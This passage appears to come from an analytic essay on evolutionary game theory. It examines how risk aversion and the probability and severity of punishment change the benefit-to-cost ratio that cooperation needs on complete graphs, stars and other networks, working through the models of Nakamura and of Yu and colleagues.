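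With T = 2, defectors are common when people are risk-neutral. When they are risk-averse (β = −1), the population settles into a mix of many cooperators and a few punishers. Extreme risk aversion (β = −10) leads to almost full cooperation, and extreme risk seeking (β = 10) to almost full defection.

An extremely risk-averse copier judges a strategy almost entirely by its worst possible outcome. Whether punishers fine all defectors or one at random, that outcome is 0 for a cooperator and −3 for a defector. A punisher's worst outcome is −2 if punishers fine all defectors, since it may have to punish two, and −1 if they fine one at random. An extremely risk-seeking copier looks at the best outcome, which is 2 for a defector and 1 for a cooperator or a punisher.

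Fining only exploiters works least well for risk-averse people because it makes a defector's worst outcome milder. The defector always collects 2 before paying the fine of 3, so their worst outcome is −1 instead of −3.

Risk aversion changes how many punishers cooperation needs, but it doesn't settle who will accept the loss from punishing. A punisher earns the same as a cooperator in its own games but loses some payoff whenever it catches defectors, so individuals who copy others prefer the cooperator, whatever their risk attitude. In Nakamura's model, random switching keeps supplying new punishers.

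### When people don't know the probability of punishment

Nakamura's copiers, like those in the network model of Yu and colleagues, know the true probability of punishment, z. Real people may have to guess it. If their guesses are uncertain but correct on average, the result doesn't change. Someone who thinks z is equally likely to be 0 or 0.2 values defection as if z were 0.1, because exponential utility is averaged over the possible outcomes.

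People may also dislike ambiguity, which would make defection less attractive. The Association for Psychological Science's *Similarities in Human and Chimpanzee Behavior Support Evolutionary Basis for Risk Taking* describes research finding that people are generally less willing to take risks when outcomes are more ambiguous. Nakamura cites an experiment by Toshio Yamagishi in which the existence of punishment alone promoted cooperation in early trials, and suggests that participants did not yet understand the rewards. But cooperation that comes from not knowing the odds is at least as much evidence of ambiguity aversion as of risk aversion.

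The more serious problem is that people who learn from what they see may underestimate how likely a rare punishment is. With a fine of 6, monitoring 0.5% of games is enough to deter risk-averse people who know the odds. But someone who watches 100 defections has a 61% chance of seeing no fine at all, and could reasonably conclude that defection is safe. The model's most striking result, that very rare punishment can work, therefore depends most on people knowing the probability from another source. Publicity could be that source. Nakamura notes that rulers in pre-modern societies used public executions to make people afraid of breaking norms.

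Nakamura also points out that real people differ in their attitudes to risk, while everyone in the model has the same attitude. With T = 2, F = 3 and z = 0.2, a copier with β = −1 favours cooperators over rare defectors, while a risk-neutral copier favours the defectors. In a population with both kinds of copiers, the outcome depends on the number of each and, on a network, on their positions.

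## The critical ratio when people differ in risk attitude

Unlike Nakamura, Yu and colleagues give each person on a network their own risk attitude and calculate how the mix of attitudes changes the benefit-to-cost ratio needed for cooperation. In *The evolution of social behaviors and risk preferences in settings with uncertainty*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2024) had already studied risk preferences in a well-mixed population, where everyone has an equivalent position.

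### How the model works

Everyone plays the donation game with all their neighbours and earns the average payoff. A defector is then punished with probability p. If a fraction s of the defector's neighbours cooperate, the defector earns bs without punishment and bs(1 − Bs) with it, where B is the severity of punishment, between 0 and 1. With B = 1, a punished defector whose neighbours all cooperate loses the whole payoff.

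Punishment therefore reduces a defector's payoff by Bbs². Halving the number of cooperating neighbours cuts this loss to a quarter, because the amount the defector has to lose and the share of it lost both halve.

Punishing adds Qpc to a cooperator's usual cost c, with Q between 0 and 1. This added cost applies whether or not any neighbour defects, so a cooperator earns a certain payoff of bs − c(1 + Qp). Only defection is a gamble, so the first premise of the argument for risk aversion holds by construction.

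When person i updates, i values a defecting neighbour at

bs − aᵢBbs²

where aᵢ is i's decision weight for punishment. It depends on i's risk preference Aᵢ:

aᵢ = p(1 − Aᵢ) if p ≤ 0.5

aᵢ = 1 − (1 − p)(1 + Aᵢ) if p ≥ 0.5

Both lines simplify to aᵢ = p − Aᵢ × (the smaller of p and 1 − p). A risk-neutral copier uses the true probability, p. A fully risk-averse copier doubles p if it is at most 0.5 and treats punishment as certain if it is higher. A fully risk-seeking copier ignores punishment unless p is above 0.5. At p = 0 or p = 1 there is no gamble, so every copier has the same weight.

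In the same ring of six, with b = 3 and c = 1, everyone except Dan now cooperates. Both p and B are 0.5, and punishing is free (Q = 0). Dan earns 3, or 1.5 if he is punished, while Ben and Finn earn 2 each. Cleo chooses between Ben and Dan, and Eve chooses between Finn and Dan. If Cleo has A = −0.5, she gives Dan's punished payoff a weight of 0.75, so she values him at 1.875 and favours Ben. If Eve is risk-neutral, she values Dan at 2.25 and favours him over Finn.

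A person's Aᵢ stays the same when their strategy changes, and it affects the model only through aᵢ. Cleo behaves exactly like a risk-neutral person who thinks the chance of punishment is 75%. The results below therefore apply to anyone who gives punishment that weight, for whatever reason.

### The general formula

For a lone cooperator placed at random, the fixation probability under weak selection is approximately

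1/N + (δ/N) × [b(f_b1 + f_b2) − c(f_c1 + f_c2)]

Setting the bracket to zero gives the critical ratio:

(b/c)* = (f_c1 + f_c2) / (f_b1 + f_b2)

Three of the four terms use the times tₙ from Allen and colleagues' formula. Here tₙ is how long the people at the two ends of an n-step random walk have different strategies under random copying.

| Term | Value | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| f_c1 | t₂/2 | the cost that a cooperator bears and a competitor two steps away avoids |
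| f_c2 | Qp × t₂/2 | the surcharge for punishing, which falls on the same people |
| f_b1 | (t₃ − t₁)/2 | the extra help that cooperators get from clustering |
| f_b2 | B(a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + a_N h_N) | how far punishment lowers the value that copiers put on defectors |

Without punishment, f_c2 and f_b2 are zero and the formula reduces to t₂/(t₃ − t₁).

The numbers hᵢ depend only on the network. To calculate hᵢ, we have i pick two neighbours at random, j and l, and then have l pick two of its own neighbours at random, k and m. The same person may be picked twice. We then take the expected total time during which j, k and m cooperate while l defects, and multiply it by i's degree divided by the sum of all degrees. Punishment matters to i at these times because i is choosing between a cooperator, j, and a defector, l, who has something to lose. We need two of l's neighbours because the loss depends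 on s².

The denominator is linear in the weights, and therefore in the attitudes. Raising Aᵢ by 0.1 lowers the denominator by the same amount regardless of i's starting attitude or anyone else's attitude. The critical ratio is not linear in the attitudes, because they are in its denominator. Its reciprocal, (c/b)*, is often clearer to use. It is the highest cost per unit of benefit at which selection still favours cooperation, and it is linear in each person's attitude.

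Since hᵢ is a length of time multiplied by a fraction, it can't be negative. Making any one person more risk-averse therefore never lowers a cooperator's fixation probability, on any network, as long as b is positive and selection is weak. This result depends on the assumption that only defection is risky, so it doesn't cover games in which cooperators also face risk.

Severity and weight matter only through their product. If punishment becomes twice as severe, an authority or a community can halve the probability of punishment (from any p up to 0.5) without changing f_b2. Large fines have a much stronger effect than this under Nakamura's exponential utility.

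### How the proof works

Yu and colleagues use the method from McAvoy and Allen's *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection*. It starts from the fixation probability under purely random copying, 1/N, and calculates how payoffs change it.

The first step is to calculate how payoffs change the expected share of cooperators in a single update. When i updates, payoffs shift the chance that i copies a given neighbour in proportion to i's valuation of that neighbour minus i's average valuation of all neighbours. Adding up these shifts over everyone who might update gives the expected change in the cooperators' share for any arrangement of cooperators and defectors. The share gives more weight to people with more neighbours, because their strategies are more likely to be copied.

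We then multiply the push in each arrangement by the expected time the population spends there, and add the results to 1/N. Under weak selection, we can use the times for random copying, since payoffs change them too little to matter. Attitudes don't affect random copying, so hᵢ depends only on the network.

A population of 100 has 2¹⁰⁰ possible arrangements, far too many to list. But each push depends on only a few people at a time, so we only need to know how long small sets of people all cooperate. We can find this by tracing strategies backwards. Each person copied their strategy from someone, who copied it from someone else, and these lines of descent eventually merge in a common ancestor. We can find the expected merging times by solving a set of linear equations.

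In the ordinary donation game, the sets are pairs. With punishment, each set contains four people: the cooperator j, the defector l and two of l's neighbours. Among 100 people there are 4,950 pairs but 3.9 million sets of four. McAvoy and Allen's general bound on computing time grows with the sixth power of the population for pairs and the twelfth power for sets of four, so doubling the population multiplies the bound by 64 for pairs and by 4,096 for sets of four. This probably explains why Yu and colleagues use scale-free and small-world networks of only 9 or 10 people when they compare the influence of different nodes.

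### The complete graph

When everyone is everyone else's neighbour, the equations are simple enough to solve by hand. The expected merging times are proportional to 1/2 for a pair, 2/3 for a set of three and 3/4 for a set of four. The critical ratio is

(b/c)* = 6(1 + Qp)(N − 1)² / [BN(N + 1)ā − 6(N − 1)]

where ā is the average decision weight. If Ā is the average risk preference, ā equals p minus Ā times the smaller of p and 1 − p.

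All N people are equally likely to update and have equivalent neighbours, so hᵢ is the same for everyone and only the average matters. If half the people are fully risk-averse and half are fully risk-seeking, the critical ratio is the same as if everyone were risk-neutral.

Let N = 100, B = 0.5, p = 0.5 and Q = 0. Then f_c1 is 49, f_c2 is 0, f_b1 is −0.495 and f_b2 is 4.21ā. With neutral copiers, ā is 0.5 and the ratio is 49/(2.10 − 0.495), or about 30.5. Other averages give:

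| Average risk preference Ā | Average weight ā | (b/c)* |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 13.2 |
| −0.5 | 0.75 | 18.4 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 30.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 88 |
| 0.765 | 0.118 | infinite |
| 1 | 0 | −99 |

When the average risk attitude Ā is above about 0.765, the critical ratio is negative and no benefit is large enough for selection to favour cooperation. At Ā = 1, copiers ignore punishment and the ratio is −99, the same as for 100 well-mixed people without punishment.

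The highest tolerable cost per unit of benefit falls steadily as Ā rises, from 0.076 at Ā = −1 to 0.033 at Ā = 0 and −0.010 at Ā = 1. It passes through zero at Ā = 0.765, where the critical ratio jumps from a huge positive number to a huge negative one, so the jump does not reflect a sudden change for cooperators.

In a very large population, the formula approaches 6(1 + Qp)/(Bā). The 6 comes from how punishment builds up as cooperation spreads. If a share x of a large population cooperates, cooperators and defectors receive the same help, so with free punishment cooperation looks better on average when

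āBbx² > c

When a process starts with one cooperator, most contests between cooperators and defectors happen while x is still low. Weighting each value of x by 1 − x accounts for this, and the weighted average of x² is 1/6. Selection then favours cooperation if āBb/6 > c.

Cooperators and defectors receive the benefits of cooperation equally, so b matters in this condition only because it determines how much defectors can lose. If punishment took a fixed amount instead of a share of the defector's earnings, a larger b would not help cooperation in a large well-mixed population. The critical benefit-to-cost ratio here is therefore a requirement on the size of the punishment relative to the cost of cooperating.

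### What selection favours along the way

A lone cooperator among 99 defectors has almost no power to punish. With b = 30 and B = 0.5, punishment lowers each defector's payoff by about 0.0015, while cooperating would lower it by 1. Sasaki and Uchida (2013), in *The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion*, list the weak effect of a rare punisher on a society of free riders as one of two well-known difficulties with costly punishment. Attitudes to risk make no real difference at this stage because defectors face hardly any risk.

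Cooperation begins to look better than defection only after enough people cooperate. *Punishment in bipartite societies* (2026) finds the same pattern in a well-mixed public goods game with punishment, where cooperation succeeds only if its starting share exceeds a tipping point. In the example with 100 people and a benefit-to-cost ratio of 40, the tipping point is 38 cooperators if copiers are risk-neutral, 27 if they are fully risk-averse, and 53 if their average risk preference is 0.5.

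At the critical ratio, the tipping point is 42 cooperators, whatever the average risk attitude. Selection can therefore "favour" cooperation in the technical sense while working against it until more than 40% of the population cooperates. Cooperation that starts with a single individual has to spread that far largely by chance.

The effect on fixation probability is correspondingly small. With b = 40, c = 1 and δ = 0.001, a lone cooperator's chance of taking over is about 0.93% without punishment. With punishment, it is about 1.02% if copiers are risk-neutral and 1.10% if they are fully risk-averse. Under neutral drift, it is 1%.

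The critical ratio also depends on how we define success. Another common test, which McAvoy and Allen discuss, is whether a lone cooperator among defectors is more likely to take over than a lone defector among cooperators. Allen and colleagues find that the two tests agree in the donation game without punishment. They differ here because punishment is strongest when cooperators are common, so it helps cooperators resist a lone defector much more than it helps a lone cooperator spread. For the same 100 people, the critical ratio under the second test is 13.4 instead of 30.5 with neutral copiers, and 6.3 instead of 13.2 with fully risk-averse ones. Risk aversion roughly halves the ratio on either test.

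### Does risk aversion rescue cooperation?

Within the model, risk aversion promotes cooperation, as Yu and colleagues conclude. They also conclude that it can make cooperation succeed on networks where it would otherwise fail, but this is misleading for the example above, because the ratio is already positive when the average attitude is neutral. Adding punishment moves the ratio from −99 to 30.5, and risk aversion then lowers it to 13.2.

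We can separate the effects of punishment and risk aversion by comparing the highest tolerable cost per unit of benefit, which is −0.010 without punishment, 0.033 with punishment and neutral copiers, and 0.076 with punishment and fully risk-averse copiers. Each step adds 0.043. The steps are equal whenever punishment has no cost and p is at most 0.5, because full risk aversion doubles the weight that a neutral copier gives to punishment. Full risk seeking reduces that weight to zero, so punishment has no effect.

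Varying the probability of punishment gives these critical ratios for 100 people, again with B = 0.5 and Q = 0:

| p | Fully risk-averse | Risk-neutral | Fully risk-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −99 | −99 | −99 |
| 0.1 | 141 | −661 | −99 |
| 0.25 | 30.5 | 88 | −99 |
| 0.5 | 13.2 | 30.5 | −99 |
| 0.75 | 13.2 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| 1 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 |

Risk attitudes have no effect in the first and last rows, where the outcome of defecting is certain. They matter most at p = 0.5, the value Yu and colleagues use in their network comparisons. The effect would be much smaller in a society that punishes defectors nearly always or hardly ever.

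In the row for p = 0.1, punishment alone doesn't make the ratio positive, but punishment together with full risk aversion does. For 100 people with B = 0.5, this happens when p is between about 5.9% and 11.8%. Below that range, even a fully risk-averse population can't support cooperation, because nobody's weight can exceed 2p. In Nakamura's model, by contrast, very rare punishment can be enough.

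Cooperation made possible in this way still needs a very large benefit. At p = 0.1, a cooperator has to provide 141 units of benefit for each unit of cost. Even at p = 0.5, the required ratio is 13.2, about three times the 4.26 that 100 people with four neighbours each need without any punishment. When punishment is certain and as harsh as possible (B = 1), the complete graph still requires 6.2. On the sparser network, clustering already makes f_b1 positive, so cooperation doesn't depend on punishment or risk aversion, which can only lower the required ratio further.

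### Groups too small to rescue

Population size creates another limit. For the ratio on a complete graph to be positive, the denominator must be positive, which means that

N + 2 + 2/(N − 1) > 6/(Bā)

The value of ā is at most 1. With ā = 1 and B = 0.2, the right-hand side is 30, and the smallest group that meets the condition has 28 people. In any smaller group, selection cannot favour cooperation, whatever the benefit, the probability of punishment or the mix of attitudes.

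A larger benefit b can't make up for weak punishment. As in the game without punishment, helping puts a cooperator at a disadvantage of b/(N − 1) compared with each of the others, which is large in a small group. Punishment counters this disadvantage, but the loss it causes is also proportional to b, so if punishment is too weak to outweigh the disadvantage at one value of b, it is too weak at every value.

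With p = 0.5, there is a range of group sizes in which risk aversion decides the matter:

| Severity B | Too small for any attitude | Needs risk aversion | Positive even if everyone is neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9 or fewer | 10 to 21 | 22 or more |
| 0.2 | 27 or fewer | 28 to 57 | 58 or more |

For example, a group of 40 people with B = 0.2 has a critical ratio of about −130 if everyone is risk-neutral and 97 if everyone is fully risk-averse. The claim that risk aversion rescues cooperation is correct for this group. In larger groups, punishment rescues cooperation even without risk aversion.

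In one check, Yu and colleagues simulated a complete graph of 10 people with B = 0.2, using a smooth version of the decision weights. They found that the critical ratio rises with the average risk preference, as the theory predicts. But a group of 10 is far below the minimum of 28. The original formula gives ratios of −15.2, −11.3 and −9 for average attitudes of −1, 0 and 1, and the smooth weights can't make these ratios positive either, because the weights also never exceed 1. The simulation therefore supports the direction of the effect but doesn't provide a case in which selection favours cooperation.

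### Free punishment and cooperators who don't punish

Yu and colleagues set Q = 0 in their network comparisons, so punishing doesn't reduce the punisher's payoff. In the model, a positive Q multiplies the critical ratio by 1 + Qp, which is at most 2, and doesn't change its sign. In the example with 100 neutral people and p = 0.5, raising Q from 0 to 1 increases the ratio from 30.5 to 45.7.

Costly punishment gives risk aversion an extra advantage. Fully risk-averse copiers treat a 50% chance of punishment as a certainty, but cooperators bear only the surcharge for a 50% chance. With Q = 1, the critical ratio is then 19.8. Neutral copiers are deterred as strongly only when punishment is certain (p = 1), and the full surcharge raises the critical ratio to 26.4.

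The model of Yu and colleagues assumes that everyone who cooperates also punishes, so it leaves out a more serious problem, which is that cooperators might decline to punish. The second difficulty Sasaki and Uchida list is that selection often eliminates punishers when cooperators who don't punish are present. *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns* (2026) allows for this by making punishers a third strategy alongside ordinary cooperators and defectors. A punisher contributes to the group and gives up some of its own payoff for every defector it fines.

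If we added a cooperator who doesn't punish, that person would save Qpc. The saving is certain, so all copiers would value it equally, whatever their attitude to risk. It would also continue after the last defector was gone, since the surcharge doesn't depend on the number of defectors. In a large well-mixed population, one person's refusal to punish has almost no effect on how much defectors lose, so refusing would raise that person's payoff, and this would remain true as more people refused.

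Setting Q = 0 removes the saving but doesn't protect punishment. Cooperators who punish and those who don't would then earn the same, so those who don't could become common by chance. If they did, defectors would face less punishment.

*Evolution of prosocial punishment in unstructured and structured populations* reports that theoretical models have solved both free-rider problems together when another mechanism, such as network structure or reputation, already supports cooperation. The complete graph has no such mechanism, so the assumption that every cooperator punishes is hard to justify there. Sasaki and Uchida propose excluding free riders from sharing the benefits, and find that this can solve both problems even when exclusion lowers the excluder's payoff and sometimes fails.

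### Known risk, weak selection and pairwise games

Assuming that copiers know the probability of punishment is reasonable when p = 0.5, since someone who watches five defections has a 97% chance of seeing at least one punished. The assumption is harder to accept at the low values of p where risk aversion determines whether the ratio is negative or positive. Copiers also have to know how many of a neighbour's neighbours cooperate, because that determines what the neighbour stands to lose. People in a sparse network may not know this.

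Weak selection, the assumption that payoffs influence copying only slightly, is a stronger assumption here than in the ordinary donation game. Allen and colleagues found their formula accurate when cooperating reduced fitness by 2.5%, but the benefits they tested were modest. At the same strength of selection, a benefit 30 times the cost would add 75% to fitness, which is too much for the assumption to hold. For the formula to apply at such high ratios, the cost of cooperating must be a much smaller fraction of fitness.

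The result that only the average attitude matters also depends on weak selection. At the other extreme, people always copy whichever neighbour looks best. Suppose a copier in the ring of six chooses between a cooperator worth 2 and Dan, who earns 3 or 1.5 with equal probability. The copier values Dan at 1.5 if fully risk-averse, 2.25 if neutral and 3 if fully risk-seeking. If all copiers are neutral, they all copy Dan. If half are fully risk-averse and half are fully risk-seeking, only half copy Dan, although the average attitude is the same. Under weak selection, each copier's chance of copying Dan shifts only slightly, in proportion to how they value him, so the average shift is the same as if everyone were neutral.

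Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their model covers only games between two people, whereas many real dilemmas involve groups. Extending the proof to group games could take a lot of work. Wang and colleagues point out that an ordinary public goods game still requires merging times only for pairs, but that more complicated payoffs may require them for larger sets.

Groups would also make risk attitudes harder to represent. A defector in the current model has two possible payoffs, with punishment and without it, so a single weight describes how a copier values the gamble. If several group members decided independently whether to punish, the defector might face no fine, one fine or many. A copier would then need a weight for each outcome, and a single number A would not be enough unless the model also specified how the copier transforms the whole distribution.

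## What the variance does and whose attitude counts

On a complete graph, only the average attitude matters. For a star with one hub and n leaves, Yu and colleagues derive the critical ratio

(b/c)* = 12n(1 + Qp) / [(4n + 1)Bp(1 − A_r)]

when p is at most 0.5. A_r is the risk preference of the hub, and the leaves' attitudes don't appear at all. When p is higher, the hub's decision weight takes the place of p(1 − A_r) in the formula.

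### Why the leaves' attitudes don't count

In a star, only the hub's attitude to risk can influence copying, because only the hub has a choice of whom to copy. A leaf can copy only the hub, however it values the hub's payoff. In the general formula, hᵢ is zero for every leaf because both of the neighbours it picks are the hub, which can't cooperate and defect at the same time.

Suppose there are 99 leaves, with B = 0.2, p = 0.5 and Q = 0. The last column of this table gives the ratio for a complete graph of 100 people with the same average attitude:

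| Hub | Leaves | Average attitude | (b/c)* on the star | (b/c)* on the complete graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | −0.98 | infinite | 42 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 141 |
| −1 | +1 | 0.98 | 15 | −102 |

In the first row, 99 out of 100 people are as risk-averse as the model allows, but no benefit is large enough for selection to favour cooperation on the star. If we swap the attitudes, so that almost everyone is fully risk-seeking, the star needs a ratio of only 15.

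A contest between two leaves shows where these values come from. A defecting leaf earns b while the hub cooperates and nothing while the hub defects, so it can lose earnings only while the hub cooperates. If copying is random and the process starts with one cooperator, the hub of a large star cooperates for a third of the time during which one leaf cooperates and another defects. Punishment therefore lowers the hub's valuation of a defecting leaf by a_r × Bb/3 on average, where a_r is the hub's decision weight. Selection favours cooperation if this reduction exceeds c. On a large complete graph, the corresponding fraction is one-sixth rather than one-third.

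Punishment alone lowers the star's critical ratio from infinity to 30 if the hub is risk-neutral, and making the hub fully risk-averse halves it. Small stars can also support cooperation without risk aversion. On a complete graph with B = 0.2, groups of 27 or fewer can't support cooperation whatever their members' risk attitudes, but even a star with two leaves has a finite critical ratio (about 13 if the hub is fully risk-averse), because all the leaves receive the same help from the hub.

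Selection can have only a small effect on a network with a low critical ratio, so the warning in *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection* against comparing networks by this ratio alone applies here. If everyone is fully risk-averse, the critical ratio is 15 on the star and 41 on the complete graph. But when b/c is 60, payoffs raise a lone cooperator's fixation probability more than seven times as much on the complete graph as on the star. Only one person in 100 on the star makes a real choice, so payoffs can rarely influence copying.

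The leaves' risk attitudes don't matter partly because of the copying rule. If a leaf could keep its strategy, it would compare its own payoff with the hub's, and a defecting leaf that disliked the risk of punishment would be more inclined to switch.

In *Dynamical heterogeneity reverses structural suppression of cooperation*, Wang (2026) studies a rule of this type without risk. Each person gives some weight to their own current strategy and consults some of their neighbours. Someone who consults one neighbour and gives their own strategy no weight copies at random, as a leaf does, but with any positive weight they have two options to compare.

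### Variance matters through covariance

The star also shows that we can't predict from the variance of attitudes whether cooperation becomes easier or harder. In the first and last rows of the table, the variance is the same (about 0.04), but the outcomes are opposite.

A more general rule follows from the formula of Yu and colleagues. It is a deduction from their formula, not a result they report. Decision weights affect the critical ratio only through the sum a₁h₁ + … + a_N h_N in the denominator. Each weight is aᵢ = p − mAᵢ, where m is the smaller of p and 1 − p. If H is the total of all the hᵢ, the sum equals

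H(p − mĀ) − mN × Cov(A, h)

The covariance, Cov(A, h), is positive if people with a large hᵢ tend to be more risk-seeking than average, and negative if they tend to be more risk-averse. It equals the correlation between A and h multiplied by their standard deviations.

With linear weights, the average attitude therefore matters on every network, and the variance matters only if attitudes are correlated with h. If we keep everyone's position and the average attitude fixed but double each attitude's distance from the average, the covariance doubles, and so does its effect on the denominator.

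On the star with 99 leaves, a small variance can have a large effect. If the hub is fully risk-averse and every leaf has a risk preference of 1/99, the average attitude is neutral and the variance is only 0.01, but the critical ratio falls from 30 to 15. If instead the hub is neutral, 49 leaves are fully risk-averse, 49 are fully risk-seeking and one is neutral, the variance is 0.98 and the ratio stays at 30.

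If attitudes are assigned at random, regardless of position, the covariance is zero on average but not in every network. For example, if each person on the star is equally likely to be fully risk-averse or fully risk-seeking, half of such stars have a critical ratio of 15, so the highest tolerable cost per unit of benefit is 0.067. The other half have an infinite critical ratio, so the highest tolerable cost is zero. The average, 0.033, is the same as if everyone were neutral. Chance alone can therefore create large differences between otherwise identical communities when a few people have most of the influence.

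### Why hubs usually count more

We can split hᵢ into parts to see who has the most influence. Its definition includes i's degree, kᵢ, as a share of all degrees, and i also picks two neighbours at random, who are different people with probability 1 − 1/kᵢ. Multiplying kᵢ by this probability gives kᵢ − 1. Person i's influence is therefore proportional to kᵢ − 1 times the average time during which one of their neighbours cooperates while a different one defects and has something to lose.

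A person with one neighbour has no influence. If the time term were the same for everyone, a person with ten neighbours would have nine times as much influence as a person with two. The hub has more influence because it is more likely to have a real choice and because more people later copy what it chooses. Everyone updates equally often, so the hub doesn't gain influence by choosing more often.

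The time term can strengthen or weaken this pattern because it depends on the surrounding network.

Yu and colleagues tested the effect of hubs on three scale-free and three small-world networks. In a scale-free network, most people have few ties and a few people, the hubs, have many. A small-world network has mostly local ties and some long-distance shortcuts. They kept the average attitude neutral and increased the variance, with B = 0.2, p = 0.5 and Q = 0. The critical ratio rose when people with more neighbours were more risk-seeking and fell when they were more risk-averse.

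They found the same difference in 50 random networks of 9 or 10 people. In another test, they changed one person's attitude from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.2 while everyone else stayed neutral. The critical ratio changed more steeply when that person had more neighbours.

The single-person test is the most informative because changing Aᵢ alone alters the denominator by an amount proportional to hᵢ, so the test measures hᵢ almost directly. The tests with growing variance add less because their result follows from the formula once we know that influence rises with degree. Their networks are also very small where the paper gives a size. With 9 or 10 people, "scale-free" can mean little more than that one or two of them have most of the ties.

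### Other differences between hubs and their neighbours

Two studies that don't model risk also found that a difference between people matters more when it is correlated with degree. In the model described above, Wang varies how many neighbours people consult and how much weight they give to their own strategy. On scale-free networks, cooperation generally needs a lower benefit-to-cost ratio if hubs consult more neighbours. It also helps if hubs give more weight to their own strategy, unless the population's average weight is low. Wang finds that these differences have little or no effect on networks where everyone has the same degree.

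The variance doesn't have a consistent effect in Wang's results either. If people give a lot of weight to their own strategy, cooperation does best when the number of neighbours they consult has a low variance and rises with degree. If they give their own strategy no weight, a higher variance helps, again provided that hubs consult more neighbours.

Meng, Cornelius and colleagues (2023), in *Doubly heterogeneous networks facilitate the emergence of collective cooperation*, varied how often people update in simulations of four types of network with about 100 nodes and an average degree of 6. When everyone updated equally often, scale-free networks needed the highest benefit-to-cost ratio for cooperation. When each person's update rate was inversely proportional to their degree, scale-free networks needed the lowest ratio, which was below the average degree. Cooperation was harder when hubs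 updated more often than others.

"Risk attitudes and the evolution of cooperation on networks" explains this with two stars joined at their hubs. When cooperation takes over, it usually reaches one hub first, then that hub's leaves, then the other hub and its leaves. If a hub copies a single defector before its leaves have become cooperators, the process can fail. A hub that rarely updates gives its leaves time to copy it.

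A risk-averse hub also tends to keep cooperating longer, but the effect is much weaker than that of slow updating. The hub updates as often as anyone else and, under weak selection, copies cooperators only slightly more often than a neutral hub would. Slow updating changes how long strategies last even when copying is purely random.

In the formula of Meng and colleagues, the weight on each person is proportional to their degree, whatever their update rate. A hub that updates half as often makes half as many choices, but others have twice as long to copy each one, so the two effects cancel. The same cancellation should apply to the degree part of hᵢ, so slow updating should not make a hub's attitude count for less through that part, although it would also change the time term.

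### Does betweenness matter?

Degree can't explain differences in influence between people with the same number of neighbours. Yu and colleagues look for an explanation in betweenness centrality, which measures how often a node lies on the shortest paths between other nodes. They conclude that, among people of equal degree, those with lower betweenness have more influence on cooperation.

Yu and colleagues' main evidence comes from 600 random regular graphs, 100 of each of six sizes, in which everyone has the same degree. They kept the average attitude neutral and compared two arrangements. In the first, people with higher betweenness were more risk-seeking, and in the second they were more risk-averse. According to the main text, the critical ratio was generally lower in the first arrangement. People with low betweenness are risk-averse there, so the covariance rule implies, as Yu and colleagues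 conclude, that people with low betweenness have more influence.

The caption to the same results gives the opposite ordering, with the critical ratio lower when attitude and betweenness are negatively related. That would mean that people with high betweenness have more influence, yet the caption states the same conclusion as the main text. The caption also describes attitudes as varying with degree, which is impossible when everyone has the same degree.

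A supplementary test on networks of 8 and 12 nodes has a similar problem. As the variance grew, the critical ratio fell if people with high betweenness were more risk-seeking and rose if they were more risk-averse. This agrees with the main text, but the end of the caption attributes the effect to nodes with high betweenness. Most likely, the captions contain errors and the main text is right, but someone would have to recalculate the ratios to be sure.

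Yu and colleagues also simulated a random regular network with a smooth version of the decision weights. They present this as a check on betweenness, but they assigned attitudes by closeness centrality, which measures how near a node is to all the others. The two measures are often correlated, but they can rank nodes differently.

The remaining evidence comes from two stars of different sizes, joined by a tie between one leaf of each. These two leaves, the bridge nodes, have two neighbours each. The bridge node in the smaller star has the lower betweenness, and its attitude affected the critical ratio more strongly.

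This comparison can't separate betweenness from the size of the star. If the stars have n₁ and n₂ leaves, including the bridge nodes, then n₁(n₂ + 1) pairs of people are connected only through the first bridge node and n₂(n₁ + 1) only through the second. With 5 and 10 leaves, these numbers are 55 and 60, so the two bridge nodes have nearly the same betweenness despite the difference in star size. Their surroundings differ in other ways that could explain the result.

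Yu and colleagues suggest that the bridge node in the smaller star is more likely to pass its strategy to its hub, and from there to the whole population. The first step is correct, since under random copying a hub with 5 neighbours copies the bridge node a fifth of the time, compared with a tenth for a hub with 10. But the smaller hub also has fewer neighbours who might copy it. These two effects cancel exactly, because the chance that one person's strategy eventually takes over under random copying is proportional to that person's degree, and both bridge nodes have degree 2.

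If the two bridge nodes differ in influence, the cause must be the time term in hᵢ, which measures how often the bridge node has to choose between a cooperator and a defector who has something to lose. Betweenness may correlate with this term on some networks. But anyone who can calculate the critical ratio already has hᵢ, so betweenness would be useful mainly as a rough guide on networks too large for the exact calculation.

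Even if Yu and colleagues are right about the direction, the bridge nodes have little of the total influence. When the two stars have 5 and 10 leaves, the degree-minus-one part of hᵢ is 4 and 9 for the hubs, 1 for each bridge node and 0 for the other leaves. Cooperation on this network also doesn't depend on anyone's attitude. Allen and colleagues calculate that, on two large stars joined through leaves, cooperation needs a benefit-to-cost ratio of only 3 without punishment.

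### When the average attitude isn't enough

The covariance rule relies on the decision weight changing in a straight line as the attitude changes. Yu and colleagues chose linear weights to make the mathematics manageable, and also tried a smooth alternative:

a = (1 − e^(10Ap)) / (1 − e^(10A))

If A = 0, the weight is p. At p = 0.5, the formula simplifies to a = 1/(1 + e^(5A)), an S-shaped curve that falls from 0.99 for a fully risk-averse copier to 0.01 for a fully risk-seeking one. Most of the change happens near A = 0. Someone who is already quite risk-averse gives punishment nearly all the weight, so becoming even more risk-averse makes little difference.

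Suppose everyone in a population has a risk preference of −0.5, which gives a weight of 0.92. If half move to −1 and the other half move to 0, the average preference stays the same. The first group's weight rises only to 0.99, while the second group's falls to 0.5, so the average weight drops to 0.75. The variance harms cooperation even on a complete graph, where variance has no effect if the weights are linear.

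The reverse happens in a risk-seeking population. At A = 0.5 the weight is only 0.08, so copiers nearly ignore punishment. If half the population moves to A = 0 and half to A = 1, the average weight rises to 0.25.

These examples work because the curve bends in opposite directions on the two sides of neutrality. For small differences between people, the average weight is roughly

a(Ā) + ½a″(Ā) × Var(A)

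where a″ measures how the curve bends. It is negative for risk-averse attitudes at p = 0.5 and positive for risk-seeking ones.

The table below gives the results for a complete graph of 100 people with B = 0.5 and Q = 0. With linear weights, none of these splits would change the critical ratio.

| p | Everyone starts at | Halves move to | Average weight | (b/c)* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 and 0 | 0.92 → 0.75 | 14.4 → 18.5 |
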